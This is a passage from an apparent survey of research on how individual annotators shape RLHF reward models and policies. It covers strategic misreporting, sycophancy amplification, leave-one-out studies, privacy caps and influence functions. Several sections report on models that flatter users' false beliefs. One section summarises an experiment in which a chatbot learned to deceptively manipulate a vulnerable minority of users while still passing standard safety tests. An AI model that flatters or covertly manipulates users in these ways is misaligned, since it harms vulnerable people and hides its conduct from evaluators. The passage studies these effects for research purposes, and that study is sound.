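The example so far assumes that everyone answers honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators may behave strategically once they understand how their choices will be combined. A could exaggerate by picking the long answer every time instead of 90% of the time. The pooled win rate would rise from 80% to 88%, and with $\beta=0.5$ the policy would give the long answer 98% of the time. If the other four retaliated by never picking it, the pooled rate would only fall back to 80%.

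Lying about a different pair can work better. Suppose there are also medium-length answers, and everyone likes short ones least. A prefers long to medium, and the others prefer medium to long. If everyone is honest, medium has the highest Borda score as long as A supplies less than half of the comparisons. But if A pretends to like medium answers least, long has the highest score once A's share exceeds one third. An annotator with 40% of the data could therefore make long win by lying about medium and short answers, a pair on which everyone actually agrees.

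Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that one strategic person out of $k$ can make the resulting policy almost worthless to the group.

The proof uses three qualities of an answer, which we can call accuracy, a mention of annotator 1's favourite brand, and bullet points. Annotator 1 cares only about the brand, everyone else cares only about accuracy, and nobody cares about bullet points. One answer is accurate. The other has no accuracy, a barely noticeable mention of the brand and plenty of bullet points. If annotator 1 claims to care about bullet points as much as all the others together care about accuracy, the second answer narrowly wins.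 Annotator 1 gains almost nothing from this lie, while everyone else loses all the accuracy they wanted.

This result depends on one person's strategy, not the volume of their labels, because every annotator in the analysis supplies the same number of comparisons. The method fits a separate reward function for each person and adds the functions up, so a claim of enormous intensity enters the total at full strength. Ordinary pooled training is harder to attack this way if other people cover the same material. Someone who supplies 0.1% of the comparisons on a pair of answers can't move the pair's win rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. That limit doesn't apply to topics or qualities that nobody else's comparisons cover.

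Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy for the group, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must always follow one fixed annotator, always choose between the same two answers, or choose at random among such rules. If the method follows one annotator and the other $k-1$ all want something else, it satisfies one person when it could have satisfied $k-1$. With five annotators, the policy might achieve only a fifth of the possible benefit. A dataset in which one person makes every comparison also satisfies strategyproofness, so the property doesn't prevent one annotator from having all the influence.

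Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled training is itself strategyproof in the limit where annotators choose without noise. It then works like their lottery, and a person whose turn comes up can only lose by giving the wrong answer. But real choices are noisy, which lets A turn 90% into 100%. Their deployed model also follows the predicted probabilities, whereas the lie about medium-length answers relies on a model that favours the top-scoring answer more than those probabilities do. Even without noise, the lottery can lose nearly all of the achievable benefit in the worst case, so the two papers are compatible.

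### A median instead of an average

If the developers can accept a small incentive to lie, they can do better. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on known features of the answers, such as length or formality, and works as follows:

1. Fit the weights separately for each annotator.
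2. Put a margin of error around each person's weights, wider where their comparisons reveal less.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, considering every value within the margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

The median discourages exaggeration. Treating the gaps in the running example as weights on length gives A a weight of 2.20 and everyone else a weight of −0.41. The average is 0.12 and the median is −0.41. If A claims a weight of 10, the average jumps to 1.68 and the median doesn't move. For the same reason, an honest strong preference from A doesn't move the median either. The median also gives A one vote in five, whatever share of the comparisons A made, provided that the developers know who made each one.

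The guarantees also assume that the policy can adjust every feature independently, so that the achievable combinations form a box. In practice, length and completeness tend to rise together, so some of those combinations can't be achieved. Each annotator's comparisons must also be informative about every policy that could result, not just the best one, because an annotator who lies could steer training towards almost any other.

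With $n$ comparisons from each of $k$ annotators and $d$ features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{d/n}, \qquad \text{loss to the group} \lesssim \sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is large when the annotator's comparisons provide little information about some possible policy. The factor $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the best policy is covered by the comparisons of the annotator who covers it worst. Adding annotators shrinks the first part of the loss, but the second part grows with $k$. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, which makes the dataset eight times as large.

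These conditions fit existing datasets poorly. Half of PRISM's participants made 19 comparisons or fewer, while a language model has thousands of internal features. In concentrated datasets, too, almost everyone except the busiest annotators has supplied very little data. An annotator who judged only gardening answers would provide very little information about other topics. The algorithm is more useful for understanding what a defence would require than as a tool for developers to use on today's data.

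### How training amplifies a tilt towards agreement

Annotators can do damage without being strategic, for example by preferring answers that agree with the person asking. A model is sycophantic when it goes along with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how a bias in the labels can become a larger bias in the policy.

Suppose a prompt contains a false claim, and the starting model agrees with it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. At the optimum, the probability of agreement changes by

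$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score is 0.41 higher than the correcting answer's. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, then with $\beta=0.5$, a starting model that agreed with false claims 30% of the time would end up agreeing 49% of the time. In a pool like the running example's, A could raise the overall rate to 60% by choosing agreement 65% of the time while the others chose it 40% of the time. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training barely shifts a starting model that is already almost certain to agree or to correct.

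A simple majority for agreement doesn't guarantee the effect. When training pressure is weak and the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, the direction depends on the average log-odds across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, because the tenth pair's negative log-odds outweigh the other nine combined. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate $m_1$ and reverse the direction again.

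Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models lean this way by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The experiment supports the amplification step, but it can't show which annotators caused the bias toward agreement, or whether a few prolific ones did.

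Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can seem kinder, even to an annotator who knows it is wrong, or the annotator may share the prompt writer's mistaken belief. A shared mistake is most likely when the annotator wrote the prompt, so they conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent annotators would. They haven't tested this.

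Bai and colleagues' annotators worked in that way. If the conjecture is right, a prolific annotator with a misconception could write many of the prompts that express it and reward the answers that confirm it. Assigning a random half of the prompts to people who didn't write them would test the conjecture directly and provide the overlap needed for reweighting, but it wouldn't stop annotators from preferring the kinder answer.

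Developers can also limit sycophancy without knowing which annotators caused it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable automatic detector of agreement, and it doesn't remove sycophancy the starting model already has.

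## Experiments on how individual feedback carries into models

The most direct way to measure one annotator's influence is to delete that person's comparisons, refit the reward model, train a new policy against it and see what changed. No published study appears to have done all of this with real annotators. Some studies left annotators out but stopped at the reward model, while others trained a policy but changed whole groups of annotators at once or simulated them.

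One obstacle to a complete test is the amount of computation it requires. Each annotator removed requires a new reward model and a new policy, and probably several of each, because training runs differ by chance. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, describe one split of the data per person as the ideal, but they had the resources for only 25 splits in total. Developers' secrecy is another obstacle. Outsiders can't remove an annotator from a dataset that has no annotator identifiers, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

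### What leaving someone out can reveal

We could run the first half of the test on the earlier example, where A made most of the comparisons and picked the long answer 90% of the time, while B to E picked it 40% of the time. We can judge each retrained reward model by its pair accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the chosen answer higher.

| Comparisons used | Gap (long minus short) | Pair accuracy on A | Pair accuracy on B to E |
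|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1.39 | 90% | 40% |
| Without A | −0.41 | 10% | 60% |
| Without B | 1.52 | 90% | 40% |

Removing A reverses the reward model's preference. Removing B barely changes it, and pair accuracy on B's choices is 40% whether or not B's feedback is in the training data. A researcher who only checked whether reward models are less accurate for people left out of training would therefore find no problem in B's case, even though 40% is worse than chance. To detect A's influence, the researcher has to check how the model's predictions for the other four annotators change when A is removed.

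The closest experiments to this test with real annotators all measured accuracy on the annotators they left out. None reports how the scores changed for everyone else, so they are better for detecting unusual annotators than for measuring their influence.

### Annotators who wrote the examples

Concern about a few prolific annotators predates chatbots trained with RLHF. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets for which paid workers had written questions or sentences. OpenBookQA had 5,457 science questions from 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA had about 11,000 questions from 132 people. MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, had about 400,000 examples from 380 people. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018.

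In the first experiment, adding the annotator's identifier to the text of each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but a gain of that size could easily be chance.

BERT could often identify who wrote an example without being given the identifier. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognize each dataset's five most prolific annotators from their writing, and scored it on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 on MNLI.

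For each dataset, they then chose five groups of five annotators who had each written little. For each group, they trained BERT on everyone else's examples and compared its accuracy on the excluded group's examples with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. The group with the 23-point drop had written only about 44 questions, 0.8% of the total, so the drop amounts to roughly ten questions. Still, chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five groups. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups and rose for the rest.

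Leaving out the prolific annotators one at a time gave mixed results everywhere. When the annotator who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA was left out, accuracy on that person's questions was 0.9 points below the random sample, well within the margin of error. Accuracy was 13.5 points below the random sample for another prolific annotator and 8.2 points above it for a third.

These figures don't separate an annotator's influence from the difficulty of their questions, because a prolific annotator may write easy ones. Geva and colleagues therefore moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific annotator's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size the same. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the rest of that person's examples rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top annotators. If the examples had just been hard, adding a few more of them to training should have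 made little difference, so BERT had probably learned something about how each person wrote. On MNLI the change was marginal, perhaps because the dataset was much larger and its annotators had shared the work more evenly.

I think this carries over only in part to people who choose between answers, because a choice shows only which answer the person liked better, not the vocabulary, favourite topics and habits of phrasing that appear in a written question. But many preference annotators also write. Anthropic's annotators typed the prompts, and OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both prompts and replies.

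People's judgments can also identify them to some extent. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition to model disagreement between annotators. One team found that showing a language model examples of a person's past labels improved its predictions a lot, while adding demographic information made almost no difference.

### InstructGPT's held-out groups

The best-known test on preference data, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gave a much more reassuring result. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 annotators for InstructGPT, split them into five groups, and trained reward models on four groups at a time, with three random seeds each time. The models correctly predicted which of two responses an annotator preferred 72.4% of the time (plus or minus 0.4 points) for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% (plus or minus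 0.9) for those in the group left out.

A drop of 2.8 points is small. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they hadn't trained on almost as often as another annotator would have matched them. If the models had mostly learned the quirks of the people who trained them, the drop should have been much bigger. An annotator like A would also have stood out, since accuracy on A's choices falls from 90% to 10% when A is missing from training.

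The 69.6% average could hide an outlier, since four groups at 71% and one at 64% would give the same figure. The team had also screened its annotators, partly for agreement with its own researchers, and people who pass the same screening are likely to share tastes. If so, the reward model would predict the preferences of a new member of the pool well but still misjudge what people outside the pool want.

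Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed that objection with a second set of annotators, who came from the same vendors but had neither passed the screening nor produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original annotators did. This is evidence about the policy as well as the reward model, but the comparison is coarse. The original annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and an improvement that large would probably still show up if the two groups disagreed considerably about length or tone. Testing whether particular annotators had shaped the policy's behaviour would have required training a second policy without their data.

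### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues come closest to the full test for reward models. They used PRISM, with about 1,400 people, and an English-language part of Community Alignment, with about 770. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from a one-billion-parameter language model, leaving out a different selection of people each time, so that each person was missing from five runs. The effects of people left out together could be confused, so they never left out the same two people together in more than three of those five runs.

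They then calculated how much more confidently the reward models predicted a choice when they had trained on it:

$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{\text{chosen}} \succ y^{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^{\text{chosen}} \succ y^{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{left out}\big].$$

If reward models that trained on a choice give it an average probability of 95%, and models that did not give it 55%, its memorisation score is 0.40. Scores near zero were common and high ones were rare. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although validation accuracy peaked after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped training when validation accuracy peaked would probably see less memorisation.

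The researchers fitted a model to predict each comparison's score from features of the answers, the people and the dataset, to find out what the reward models had memorised. In PRISM, the most useful feature was which of 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models had learned that some language models usually write the preferred answer, and they memorised the cases where somebody chose against that pattern.

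In Community Alignment, information about the annotator was the second most useful kind of feature, mainly because of people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices noticeably worse when they were missing from training. The models never received education level as an input, so they must have picked up some trace of it from the prompts and choices. These people differed from the other annotators in how they were recruited, since nearly all of them had joined in a second wave that the dataset's makers organised to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their command of English or in the topics they discussed.

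The researchers call this a shortcut tied to how the dataset's makers recruited participants, but the effect of recruitment is hard to separate from that of education in this data. About 13% of the annotators had both joined in the second wave and had at most a secondary education, while only about 3% met just one of those conditions. If the real cause is education, the reward models had learned something about a part of the public that the rest of the dataset didn't cover, and calling that a shortcut is harsh.

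Surprisingly, the reward models also memorised choices more when annotators had a clear preference than when the choice was close. The training formula partly explains this for PRISM, because it requires a wider gap in score when the annotator reported a stronger preference. But the pattern also appeared for Community Alignment, where the training formula had no such term.

On unfamiliar comparisons, the reward models also relied too much on simple patterns, such as giving higher scores to longer answers and to answers that comply with a request. They memorised exceptions one by one. This matters for people with minority tastes because, in the running example, a reward model could memorise that B picked the short answer to one prompt and still favour long answers whenever B asks something new. Its accuracy on the training data would look fine for everybody.

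Memorisation apparently depended more on the comparison itself than on who had made it. It varied far more among one person's comparisons than between people. Some of that variation is likely to be noise, since each person was missing from only five runs, but the result still counts against the idea that reward models mainly store profiles of individuals. The main patterns held in a smaller set of runs with a model three times the size.

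Neither dataset has anyone resembling A, however, and without identifiers nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on its more concentrated data.

### From the reward model to the policy

Studies in this area usually evaluate reward models by pair accuracy, which can miss differences that show up later in the policy. *EditScore* (2025) gives a small example from image editing, using AI systems instead of human annotators. It trained two reward models on the same data, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 63.7% and 63.8% respectively. Yet the policy trained with the GPT-4.1-labelled reward model did slightly better, scoring 6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 judged the edited images and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did.

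GPT-5 was the more accurate annotator, so better labels produced a slightly worse policy. *EditScore* attributes this to the wider spread of scores from the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, which gave the policy a clearer signal. The differences are small and the annotators weren't people, but swapping one annotator for another changed the policy without changing pair accuracy. A reassuring result like InstructGPT's therefore doesn't settle how annotators affect the policy.

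In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how feedback from different groups, rather than individuals, affected the behavior of trained language models. They asked 1,095 participants in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained a separate model on each group's feedback, using equal amounts from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization instead of a reward model, and repeated the training with seven language models.

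The differences were small but fairly consistent. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a gap the researchers describe as about 3.4 percentage points. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. In all three contrasts, the better score came from training on the group that had judged the original answers more harshly, so the cause may be strictness more than a deeper difference in values.

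Replacing all of the feedback with another group's therefore moved behaviour by a few points. One person could have a larger effect than this. Each participant rated only five answers, and people within the same group disagreed a lot (their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so most individual quirks would cancel out. If one person supplied most of the data, there would be too few ratings from others to cancel out that person's quirks.

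*RE-PO* (2025) adjusts the weight of each of 227 real annotators and measures the resulting policy. Because it changes all the weights at once, the effect of any one annotator remains unknown.

### Capping what one person can do

Privacy researchers limit individual influence so that nobody can use a model to work out what one person prefers. This protection holds if the model would come out nearly the same whatever that person's labels had been. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to everything a person contributes. Its method guarantees that changing all of one person's labels can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ limits that person's influence more tightly.

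At each training step, their method computes the average direction in which each person's comparisons would push the reward model. It tends to drop people whose push is far from most of the others', then averages the rest and adds random noise. Someone like A would count once, however many comparisons they had made, and the method might drop them as an outlier. The guarantee also covers the policy as long as its training uses no more labels from the same people.

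The cap reduces performance. On a summarisation task with a small Google model, the policy beat its own starting model 63% of the time with $\varepsilon=8$ but only 39% of the time with $\varepsilon=3$, so the stricter training made it worse than no RLHF. Even $\varepsilon=3$ allows a factor of 20 in the worst case.

In these experiments, the method needed more noise when the same amount of data came from fewer people, because one person's influence is harder to hide in a smaller group. At $\varepsilon=3$, raising each person's contribution from 5 comparisons to 50 more than tripled the noise, from 0.139 to 0.461. Everyone contributed the same number of comparisons in each experiment, so the results don't show what a cap does when some people contribute far more than others.

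### Learning to treat a few users differently

A small group of people can have a large influence on a model's behavior on prompts that only they would write. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how large this influence can be in experiments where all the users were simulated.

In the main test, a chatbot plays a therapist. Each user, played by another language model, describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rates the reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Most users reward sound advice, but a vulnerable minority, whose background descriptions suggest that they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot, reward encouragement to give in. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, directly on these ratings over repeated rounds, without a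 separate reward model.

When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving appropriate advice to the rest. It needed some cue to tell them apart, but the exact cue didn't matter much, and the result held when the user descriptions no longer called anyone gullible. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In related runs, the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice.

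The researchers chose what the vulnerable users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are or how often a deployed chatbot would learn the same behaviour. It does show that feedback from a small minority can greatly change how a model treats that minority, and that average scores across all users may not reveal the change. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single ordinary user's feedback can also change a model's behaviour for all its users.

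Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its answers and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' did. Such an annotator may write many prompts, and Geva and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to recognise a prolific writer. If the policy did so, its answers would reflect that person's preferences most strongly for users who write in the same way. A developer could check for this by having someone else reword the annotator's prompts and comparing the policy's answers to the two versions.

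## Tracing a reward model's behaviour to annotators with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. This takes less compute than retraining a reward model without each annotator in turn. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. Researchers have since applied it to reward models, but only to score individual comparisons. Scoring individual annotators takes one more step, which is easy to define, but the results are harder to trust.

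### The influence of one comparison

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on comparison $i$ alone. Training has reached the minimum of $L$. If comparison $i$ now gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the slope of the new total is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0 .$$

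Differentiating this at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_i = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The parameters therefore move at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. Multiplying by the slope of the loss on a validation set, a separate batch of comparisons that the developer trusts, gives the influence of comparison $i$:

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i .$$

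If $I_i$ is positive, giving the comparison more weight would raise the validation loss, so the label is harmful as measured on that validation set. Deleting the comparison corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$ and changes the validation loss by an estimated $-I_i/n$.

The training gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ measures how strongly comparison $i$ pushes on each parameter, and it is largest when the model gave the annotator's choice a low probability. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. The same push changes a parameter very little if many other comparisons constrain it, and much more if the parameter matters only for a rare topic. The validation gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in validation loss.

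In the running example, the only parameter is the gap between the long answer's score and the short answer's. Pooled training sets it at 1.39, which gives the long answer an 80% chance of winning. Each choice of the long answer pulls the gap up with a strength of 0.2, and each choice of the short answer pulls it down with a strength of 0.8. The Hessian is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. Suppose the validation set contains only choices by annotators B to E, who pick the long answer 40% of the time. The slope of the validation loss is then $0.8-0.4=0.4$. The influence of each choice of the long answer is $0.4\times0.2/0.16=+0.5$, and that of each choice of the short answer is $-0.4\times0.8/0.16=-2$.

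### Making the calculation affordable

A real reward model has far too many parameters for this. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) built theirs from Llama-3-8B by training only small added matrices. It still had 42 million trainable parameters, so the full Hessian would have had nearly two quadrillion entries.

They used an approximation called DataInf, which needs only the gradient $v_i=\nabla\ell_i$ of each comparison and a small positive constant $\lambda$:

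$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}-\frac{v_i v_i^{\top}}{\lambda+v_i^{\top}v_i}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. DataInf treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one per comparison. Inverting that average is hard, but each simple matrix has an inverse with a known formula, so DataInf averages the inverses instead. Once gradients multiply both sides, the whole calculation reduces to dot products between pairs of gradients. Averaging the inverses isn't the same as inverting the average, and the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. At this scale nobody can compute the exact answer to see how large the error really is.

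Storage was also a problem, because each gradient occupied 160 megabytes and 100,000 comparisons would have needed 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, multiplying each entry by +1 or −1 at random, cutting the result into 65,536 equal bins and adding up the entries in each bin. The random signs make unrelated entries cancel out on average, which roughly preserves the dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. Accuracy in the tests below was almost the same either way.

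### Finding labels that someone has flipped

Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public data and planted a bias in them. To test length bias, they made the longer answer the preferred one in a random fifth of the comparisons, which changed 6.56% of all labels. To test sycophancy, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each answer was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels so that the more sycophantic answer won. They trained a reward model on each altered dataset and checked whether the flipped labels had unusually harmful influence scores.

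The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter answer was preferred, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 in which the less sycophantic answer was preferred. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Influence functions reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, where guessing gives 0.5. The best of four simpler scores, based on the reward model's confidence or on distances between its internal activations, reached 0.616 and 0.585 respectively. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also caught more flips than GPT-4o did when it judged the answers directly, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

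These scores are better for ranking labels than for deciding whether a particular label was flipped. To catch 80% of the length flips, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons, and about one in seven of those would be a flip. Catching the same share of sycophancy flips would mean flagging more than half of the dataset, and about one in sixteen flagged labels would be a flip. The original data was not clean, so some of the apparent false alarms may be labels on which the original annotators favoured length or flattery.

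A survey on the unaltered data supports that reading. Min and colleagues trained on the original labels, took the 100 that scored as most harmful on the length test, and shuffled the answers so that reviewers couldn't see which one the annotator had preferred. The reviewers judged 47 of these labels wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Among 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. With the sycophancy validation set, the corresponding counts of wrong labels were 55 and 33. "Wrong" means that the reviewers, two of whom were among the researchers, disagreed with the annotator. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time, so some of the 47 may be differences in taste.

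This study scored labels rather than real annotators. The researchers used a rule to introduce the bias, and without annotator identifiers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the 47 labels came from one person or many.

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels that scored as most harmful in the altered data and retrained. After they reversed 9.84% of the labels, pair accuracy on the length validation set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a reward model trained on the untouched data. But they had used the same validation set to choose which labels to reverse, so accuracy there would probably have risen whether or not the reward model improved in general. On the remaining validation comparisons, where annotators had preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Even the reward model trained on untouched data was only about 49% accurate across the two sets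 combined, no better than chance. The length result is therefore weak evidence that relabelling produces a better reward model. The sycophancy result is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic set and fell only from 74% to 68% on its opposite, though those sets contain just 171 and 150 comparisons.

### Alice and Bob

The same researchers tested whether influence scores could help a non-expert annotator learn from an expert. They simulated both annotators using NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, in which people had scored answers for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, prefers whichever answer has the higher weighted sum of these scores, with the most weight on correctness and a small penalty for verbosity. Bob, the non-expert, uses different weights. The researchers tried five versions of Bob, all of which gave verbosity more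 weight than correctness.

Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice only 432, and their preferences matched about 73% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated how each label affected its loss on Alice's labels. They treated the more harmful half of Bob's labels as mistakes and fitted new weights that best separated that half from the other. With the new weights, Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy on Alice's choices rose by only 2.2%. Two methods based on distances between activations made Bob's labelling worse. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for the correction to work.

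Bob's case is easier than a real one because Bob made every training comparison and followed one fixed rule. The experiment also assumes that Alice and Bob would give each answer the same score for correctness and differ only in how much they care about it. A real annotator would have to work out what a list of supposedly harmful labels had in common.

### The validation set decides who is harmful

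An influence score measures harm only relative to a validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced their length validation set with its opposite, in which the preferred answer was always the longer one, the AUC fell to 0.202 and the method ranked the planted labels among the most helpful in the dataset. Balancing the topics and labelling carefully wouldn't prevent this, because a validation set whose preferred answers are excellent but long would still favour length.

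The validation comparisons also need to resemble the training data. Using 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, again with the shorter answer preferred, reduced the AUC to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a newer model wrote its answers, so the reward model had learned little about that kind of text.

In the running example, the validation set determines which annotators look harmful. The table shows the influence of one choice of each kind and the total influence of everything A or B contributed.

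| Whose choices are in the validation set | One long choice | One short choice | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to E (40% long) | +0.5 | −2 | +200 | −50 |
| All five people equally (50% long) | +0.375 | −1.5 | +150 | −37.5 |
| A random sample of the pooled data (80% long) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only (90% long) | −0.125 | +0.5 | −50 | +12.5 |

With A's own choices as the standard, A is helpful and the other four annotators are harmful. The row of zeros is the most likely to mislead developers, who usually make a validation set by holding back a random sample of the data. That sample contains A's choices in the same proportion as the training data, so the reward model already fits it as well as it can, and no one's comparisons appear harmful. Real reward models never fit perfectly, so real scores wouldn't be exactly zero, but validating on a random sample would still mean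 treating the dominant annotator's taste as correct.

To detect A's dominance, a developer needs validation comparisons that give each person equal weight, or that come from whoever is supposed to set the standard. Min and colleagues' accuracy levelled off at about 50 validation comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy, so collecting enough of them need not cost much.

### From labels to people

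Influence is additive, so the influence of annotator $a$ is the sum over that person's comparisons:

$$I_a=\sum_{i\,\in\,a} I_i, \qquad \text{estimated change in validation loss without } a \;=\; -\frac{I_a}{n}.$$

Min and colleagues didn't combine the influence scores of each annotator's labels, which requires choosing between a total and an average. Suppose that annotator A's 800 labels have an average score of +0.01 on a validation set and annotator B's 50 labels have an average of +0.10, where positive scores mean harm. A does more damage to the reward model overall, with a total of 8 against B's 5, but B's labels are ten times as harmful on average. The total is the right figure for deciding whose data to leave out, while the average is more useful for deciding whose work to review, though B's average is less certain because it rests on only 50 labels.

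Helpful and harmful labels also cancel out. In the first row of the table, A's 720 choices of the long answer add up to +360, and A's 80 choices of the short answer add up to −160. Someone who picked the long answer exactly 80% of the time would have a total of zero, however many comparisons they made. Zero is correct here, because removing that person wouldn't change the gap.

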